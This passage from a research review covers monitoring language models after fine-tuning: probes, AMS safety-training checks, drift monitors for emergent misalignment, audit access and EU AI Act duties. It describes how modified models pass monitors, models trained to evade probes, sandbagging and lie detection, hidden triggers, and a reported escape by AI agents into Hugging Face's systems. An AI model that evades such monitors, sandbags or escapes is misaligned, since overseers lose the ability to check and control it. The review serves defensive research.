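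The traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its errors by always favouring that subject. Replacing the fine-tuned models' activations along this one direction with the base model's made the models worse at predicting their training data, but made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

The 91% is therefore a poor guide to other models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the intended facts less well. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat model left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues present the result partly as a warning that narrowly trained model organisms are unrealistically easy to detect. That warning also applies to many of the sandbagging organisms discussed earlier. A trace can also reveal the subject of the training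 without showing whether the training was harmful. For example, a trace full of medical words could come from a useful clinical model or from one trained on dangerous advice.

### Recognising altered safety training

Where the auditor has a particular worry, such as someone having removed a model's safeguards, a narrower measurement may do. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a tool from Google Cloud called AMS. It compares activations on 16 pairs of prompts, such as a request for help building an explosive device and one for help building a birdhouse. It finds the direction between the two averages and measures

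separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread

AMS repeats this with pairs for prompt injection and for requests a model should refuse. A model passes if its lowest separation is above 3.5, and AMS treats anything below 2 as a sign that safety training is missing. If a clean version of the model is available, AMS also checks that each direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with the same direction in the clean model and that the separation has changed by less than 20%.

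Messenger tested 14 public models. On harmful content, six of the seven models with ordinary instruction training had separations between 4.6 and 8.4. Two base models without such training had separations of 0.7 and 0.5, and two "uncensored" models had 1.4 and 1.3. The seventh instruction-trained model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, had a separation of 1.4, but it complied with 95% of harmful test requests, so the low separation was arguably accurate and the model's label misleading.

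Two altered models passed the separation test even though they complied with nearly every harmful request. One was a version of Gemma 2 whose maker had removed its refusals by editing the weights. Its separation was 4.5, almost the same as the original's 4.7. Messenger counts it as caught by the comparison with the clean model, because the cosine fell to 0.70 at some layers. But at the layer AMS selected, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by 15%, both within the stated limits.

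The other was DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, and neither check detected the change. Its separation was 5.5 and stayed above 4 at every layer examined, and its direction matched the clean model's. Nobody has published how its maker trained it, so the cause is uncertain, but the result makes sense because AMS measures whether a model recognises harmful requests. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, but it can still recognise such requests after it stops refusing them.

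The readings are also imprecise. Messenger classified each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, and got 10 right. Resampling the 16 prompt pairs gave 95% intervals that were typically 3.4 wide, as wide as the gap between a clear failure and a comfortable pass. Messenger concludes that an operator still has to test the model's behaviour.

### Following drift during training

A developer who runs the fine-tuning can take measurements throughout it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for LoRA training that sometimes makes a model broadly misaligned. Before training, they found seven directions in the model's activations, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps they ran 115 neutral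 prompts through the model and computed, for each direction d,

drift = (average activation now − average activation at the start)·d

The researchers measure seven changes, each the average change in the score of a frozen linear probe. They use the seven together as evidence instead of treating them as errors to correct. For each model, they fit a random forest, a standard non-linear method, to predict the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted share exceeds 6%.

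They calibrated the monitor on four training datasets and tested it on three others, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across 468 checkpoints, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. When the monitor instead used seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality, it missed 37% of dangerous checkpoints. It missed 44% with seven random directions and 24% with the total distance the activations had moved.

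The monitor is more useful for reducing testing than for giving early warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it first raised an alarm at the same checkpoint where the model's answers crossed the 6% threshold. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in four. Rank had little effect on the main direction of drift, which was nearly the same at ranks 4, 16 and 128 (cosine of at least 0.94), but the researchers do not report the same for alarm rates.

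The random forest monitor transfers badly to unfamiliar conditions. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before the researchers recalibrated it and 16% afterwards. It missed about 22% when used unchanged on full fine-tuning, and it also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. Calibration also needs dangerous examples. The monitor missed 7.6% when calibrated without any of the harmful-advice datasets, and removing a dataset about extreme sports as well raised this to 68%.

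### Two control adapters

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) uses an unusually clear control to raise an objection that applies to all of this evidence. Zolfaghari gave each of five models two LoRA adapters, one trained on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes told the activations of the two versions apart with an AUC of at least 0.9997, so they appear to detect dishonest training.

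Zolfaghari then trained two control adapters on arbitrary splits of data, with no difference in honesty between them. Probes also distinguished these, with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards in all five models. A near-perfect score therefore shows that two models were fine-tuned differently, but not whether either model's fine-tuning was harmful.

The first control result was partly an error. Short or formulaic answers can produce identical activations, and the usual data split put some copies in the training set and others in the test set, so a probe could score well by recognising copies. Zolfaghari confirmed the leak by searching for exact duplicates, then reran the analysis with all copies of an activation on the same side of the split. The corrected AUC is 0.99 to 1.00.

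Even a small shift in activations can produce this result. Suppose one adapter shifts every activation by 0.1 along some direction relative to the other. If activations normally vary by only 0.02 along that direction, the two groups' means are five standard deviations apart and the AUC is 0.9998. A space of thousands of dimensions has many directions with little variation, and a probe trained on examples from both models will find one that separates the two groups.

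Honest and dishonest training may still leave a trace of their own. The direction that separated the control adapters was almost perpendicular to the one for honesty, with an average cosine below 0.05. But the two overlap somewhat, because removing the control direction made the honesty probe less confident and increased its error measure by 4% to 23%. The honesty probe also did little better than guessing on reworded versions of the questions, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.59, which suggests that it had not found dishonesty in general. However, the adapters in that test may have had slightly different settings.

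The objection is stronger against some methods than others. LoRAScan and the monitor in *Watch the Weights* compare prompts within one model, so a shift that affects every prompt equally can't cause an alarm. The adapter classifier's training data included harmless adapters from eight datasets, which partly answers the objection. The objection is stronger against AMS's comparison with a clean model, because Messenger tested it on altered models but not on harmless fine-tunes. Its cosine limit of 0.8 corresponds to a rotation of 37°, and Tsatsos found rotations of up to 35° between a model and its ordinary successors.

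Nghiem and colleagues come closest to answering the objection. They trained each of their four models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless training also moved the activations a long way (72% as far as the dangerous training in Llama), but in a different pattern across the seven directions. The monitor's predicted misalignment for the harmless Llama runs was only 21% of that for the dangerous ones. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. It would be reasonable to require a control like this, in which only the answers change, for any method meant to detect harmful fine-tuning.

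### What each method needs

An auditor's choice depends largely on what the auditor can obtain:

| Method | Base checkpoint | Separate adapter | Known examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from the weight difference (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Yes | No | None, but plenty of ordinary traffic |
| Adapter classifier (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | No | Yes | Hundreds of adapters for the same model, labelled clean or triggered |
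| LoRAScan (Obidov and colleagues) | Yes, to run the adapter | Yes | 40 clean prompts |
| Traces on unrelated text (Minder and colleagues) | Yes | No | None |
| AMS, separation only (Messenger) | No | No | Prompt pairs, and models of known status to set thresholds |
| AMS, comparison with a clean model (Messenger) | A clean version, or its saved directions | No | The same prompt pairs |
| Trait-space monitoring (Nghiem and colleagues) | Yes, plus checkpoints during training | No | Training runs with measured misalignment |

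The classifier doesn't need the separate adapter if the base checkpoint is available. Its statistics depend only on the product of A and B, which can be recovered by subtracting the base weights from the merged weights, although rounding in the merged weights might disturb the statistics. Not every purpose requires the exact checkpoint that was fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues compared some fine-tuned chat models with the version from before chat training, and their agent identified the fine-tuning about as well as when it used the original chat model.

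A company that offers fine-tuning has or can produce everything in the table, but someone who downloads a merged model of unknown origin has much less. AMS's separation check still works in that case. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting a base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, and an auditor with only the download cannot tell which kind of model it is.

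## What can probes guarantee when anyone can fine-tune the model?

Testing a probe measures its error rates on one set of weights and one kind of input. If someone then fine-tunes the model, the probe is untested on the new weights. How reliable the old error rates remain depends mainly on who controls the new weights and who runs the monitor.

| Arrangement | Who controls the tuned weights | Who runs the monitor | Failure that matters most | Who could notice it |
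|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells fine-tuning and hosts the result | The company | The company | A stale monitor on one of many customers' models | The company, if it tests each model |
| A firm puts its own adapter on an open-weight model | The firm | The firm | A stale monitor | The firm |
| An auditor receives the base and tuned models | The developer | The auditor, for the length of the audit | Evasion | Perhaps the auditor, otherwise only the developer |
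| A private user runs a downloaded copy | The user | Nobody, unless the user wants a monitor | No monitor at all | Only the user |

### Hosted fine-tuning

A company that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models has the base checkpoint, every adapter and the training data, and customers can't switch its monitor off. The company can run labelled test prompts through each new model and refuse to serve any model on which the monitor does badly. It can therefore state the monitor's error rate on each customer's model, though only for prompts like those in the test.

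When there are many fine-tuned models, testing the probes is harder than storing them. Testing 10,000 adapters on 10,500 labelled prompts each means processing 105 million prompts. A linear probe for activations with 4096 entries takes about 16 kilobytes, so a separate probe for each adapter would fit in 164 megabytes in total. A plan that needs less computation is to start from one probe trained on many fine-tunes, run a few hundred stored harmless prompts through each new model, and run the full test only on models whose scores have changed. This would catch most shifts, but it would miss an adapter that changes the scores only on harmful prompts, so the company would still need to run the full test on some models chosen at random.

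Customers will complain when a false alarm blocks their users, but nobody complains about a miss, so the company has to look for misses itself.

A malicious customer is a harder problem, though such a customer has less control than the researchers who trained models to evade monitors, because the company can keep its probes and their scores secret. It is uncertain how much secrecy helps, since some of the models in those experiments also evaded monitors fitted afterwards.

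### A firm with its own adapter

Suppose a hospital trains a rank-16 adapter to write discharge letters and merges it into an open-weight chat model. The hospital already has a linear probe that flags requests for another patient's personal details. Privacy monitors were the most likely to go stale in Duan's benchmark, so the hospital has good reason to retest its probe.

Before merging, the hospital should save the base checkpoint, the adapter, the probe and its threshold. It also needs labelled requests that were not used to train the probe, split into one set for repairs and another for the final test. Suppose the final test has 10,000 harmless requests and 500 bad ones. If the monitor flags 1% of the harmless requests, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. If it catches 85% of the bad ones, the true rate is probably between about 82% and 88%.

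The old labels still apply, because this monitor reads requests. A monitor that reads answers would need new answers from the merged model and new labels for them. Automatic labels for those answers can be wrong. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks, then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions replied with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. On models trained with general instructions, where the replies made sense, Llama Guard's verdicts still didn't agree with those of a second classifier that judged whether the model had complied. A firm that relies on such labels should have people check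 a sample, or it may train its new probe on the labeller's mistakes.

Next, the hospital runs the final test set through the merged model and applies the old probe at its working threshold. These invented figures show why it should look at more than one number:

| Model and monitor | Harmless requests flagged | Bad requests caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint, old probe, old threshold | 1% | 85% | 0.991 |
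| Merged model, old probe, old threshold | 6% | 83% | 0.962 |
| Merged model, old probe, new threshold | 1% | 57% | 0.962 |
| Merged model, refitted probe, new threshold | 1% | 83% | 0.990 |

The AUC has fallen by only 0.029, too little to count as a big drop in Duan's study, and the monitor still catches nearly as many bad requests as before. The most visible change is a sixfold rise in false alarms. If the hospital raises the threshold to bring false alarms back to 1%, the monitor misses 43% of bad requests. A new threshold can correct for a shift in the scores, but the scores have also spread out, and those for good and bad requests are now closer together, so the probe itself needs repair.

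The hospital can refit the probe with the original training requests and labels or, if it doesn't have them, realign the probe. Either way, it has to set the threshold again. It should do all this on the repair set and use the final test set only once, because trying ten repairs on the final set and keeping the best would overstate how well that repair works. If even a refitted probe does badly, the hospital can try another layer or a non-linear probe, or pay for a separate classifier that reads the text.

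Finally, the hospital compares the merged weights with the base checkpoint. Each adapted matrix should have changed by exactly the correction the hospital trained, which has at most 16 rank-one pieces, and every other matrix should be unchanged. Rounding makes this comparison less exact. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, it can change a weight by up to 0.4%, which may be as large as the adapter's effect on that weight. It is simpler to repeat the merge with the same software and check whether the two files match. This would reveal a wrong file, a forgotten second adapter or tampering after training.

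### What the hospital still can't prove

If the repaired monitor caught all 500 bad requests in the test, the hospital could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 0.6% of such requests. That figure holds only for requests drawn from the same source as the test, so it doesn't cover new ways of asking for patient records that the test left out.

It also doesn't cover a hidden trigger. If a supplier planted one in training letters that the hospital bought, the merged model could behave well on every test request and misbehave when the trigger appears. The weight comparison would also look normal, because the trigger would be part of the correction the hospital itself trained. The hospital could also search the adapter for unusual directions or spikes, but methods that do this miss some triggers too. The weight comparison also misses any fault that was already in the open-weight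 model, because the fault cancels out when one set of weights is subtracted from the other.

The result also applies only to the version of the adapter that was tested, so a hospital that retrains its adapter every month needs to repeat the test every month. If it later combines the letter-writing adapter with one for appointment bookings, separate tests of the two are weak evidence of how the pair will behave, because their effects may not add up.

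### An auditor with both models

An outside auditor who receives both sets of weights can do all of this and also compare how the two models answer. But the auditor may not know what data the developer trained on, or whether the developer used a monitor in training. So if a probe detects no hidden knowledge, the auditor can't be sure that the model isn't evading the probe. Briefly training the tuned model on correct answers may bring out a hidden ability, as in the sandbagging exercise, but if it doesn't, only the developer could know whether the model is hiding one.

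Real audits often allow much less access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, let alone fit a probe to it.

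Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much more access to a model would help. For lie detection, they used four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and existing transcripts in which a system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. They trained small neural networks to separate lies from honest replies. The simplest detector received only the question and the reply. Others also received a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, and then activations from more and more layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They also varied the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000 and made the detectors up to 25 times larger.

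Access to a single layer made most of the difference. It raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts could make up for only part of this:

| What the detector saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A larger detector helped little, adding at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model, whose lies were hard to detect from the text, but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

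These gains mostly disappeared on other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the same detectors on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose, models that changed their answer under similar pressure, and models that contradicted their established description of themselves. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the others. On the changed answers it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Detectors that read activations usually got slightly worse on new kinds of lie when they were trained on more transcripts. On the changed answers, they also did worse than detectors that used only the word probabilities.

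The likely reason is that every lie in the training data followed an instruction to lie. The detectors never saw the instruction, but the activations may have carried traces of it, so a detector could learn to recognise a model following such an instruction. An auditor looking for lies that a developer trained into a model would then be using a detector for something else. None of the four models had been trained to lie habitually, so the study doesn't measure how much access helps to detect that kind of lying. Some of its figures are also the best of 64 runs on the test set, which makes the results look better than they are.

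One late layer is not enough for an auditor checking for sandbagging. Dingeto's probe lost most of its signal near the output, so an auditor with only the last layer could have missed the sandbagging. An auditor with only activations also can't compare weights or fine-tune the model to bring out hidden behaviour.

Activations can also help an auditor who has to rely on what a developer sends. In a separate experiment with very small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's final prediction couldn't detect this at all. Detection AUC rose by 0.08 when the auditor also saw the raw score behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first. An auditor who holds the weights can run the queries directly, but still has to establish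 that the public is using the same weights.

### A downloaded copy

A private user who runs a downloaded model can leave out the monitor, however accurate it is. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable any safeguard outside the model, which includes probes. The model writes the same text whether or not anyone computes the probe's score. Even if a developer trained the model to make bad behaviour very easy for a probe to detect, this would make no difference to a user who doesn't run one.

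The developer can't find out what the user is doing either, and can't withdraw the model. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working.

Any protection that survives in this setting has to be in the weights. One option is to filter the training data to keep the model from learning certain things. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, using less than 1% of the training computation. But the models could still answer questions about these threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for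 simple tendencies such as toxicity.

Developers can also train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning. In tests by outside teams, the best methods have lasted for several hundred training steps. Casper and colleagues doubt that even much stronger resistance would be a serious obstacle, because thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Before releasing a model, a developer can fine-tune it as a hostile user might, then use a probe to check for knowledge that the model's answers don't show. Few developers report even the fine-tuning step. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published pre-release tests of this kind. A developer could also release a model in stages, at first keeping some layers on its own servers and running a probe on them, though sending data back and forth for every token would slow the model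 down for users. This protection would end when the developer published the remaining layers.

Some users will want a monitor. For example, a historian who runs a model at home would benefit from a probe that flags invented references, and would gain nothing by evading it. The probe's accuracy then matters again, and the historian can follow the hospital's procedure on a smaller scale.

### Does the law require a retest?

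The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document the model. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

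A LoRA run comes nowhere near this. For large language models, the Commission estimates the number of calculations as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of its examples is a model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which gives about 1.66 × 10²³ calculations and a threshold of 5.5 × 10²². Suppose someone fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times. That is 15 million tokens and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations, or one part in 400,000 of the threshold. The formula even overstates the cost of LoRA, which skips most of the work of computing updates for the frozen weights. Since P is the same in both runs, the modifier would have to train on about 6 trillion tokens to reach a third.

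A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 15 million tokens would take about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or about one five-thousandth of the lower threshold. The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning won't make anyone a provider, and presents this as a way to support innovation.

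The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to its effect on a monitor. Shire and Kim disrupted a probe's false-positive rate with only 25 steps of LoRA training. The Commission's underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, that test could in principle cover a small run that removes a model's safeguards. But it is hard to say how much change is significant. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues describe the difficulty of setting such a threshold by behaviour and call for experiments on how measures of alteration relate to changes in what a model does. Tests of frozen monitors before and after fine-tuning could supply some of that evidence.

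The legal position therefore differs across the four arrangements. When a customer fine-tunes through a company's API, the Commission considers that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, which points to the company. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, further training by or for the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that hosts fine-tunes of its own systemic-risk model would then remain responsible for assessing and reducing the risks. If it used a monitor to do this, it would probably need to check that the monitor still works after fine-tuning. The hospital would not become a model provider, though it may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system built on the model. A private user who never puts the model on the market isn't a provider, however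 much computation the fine-tuning takes.

The Commission's rules on modification don't mention activation monitors or require anyone to retest a safeguard after fine-tuning. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Those requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and the one-third test excludes nearly everyone who trains a LoRA adapter from that group.
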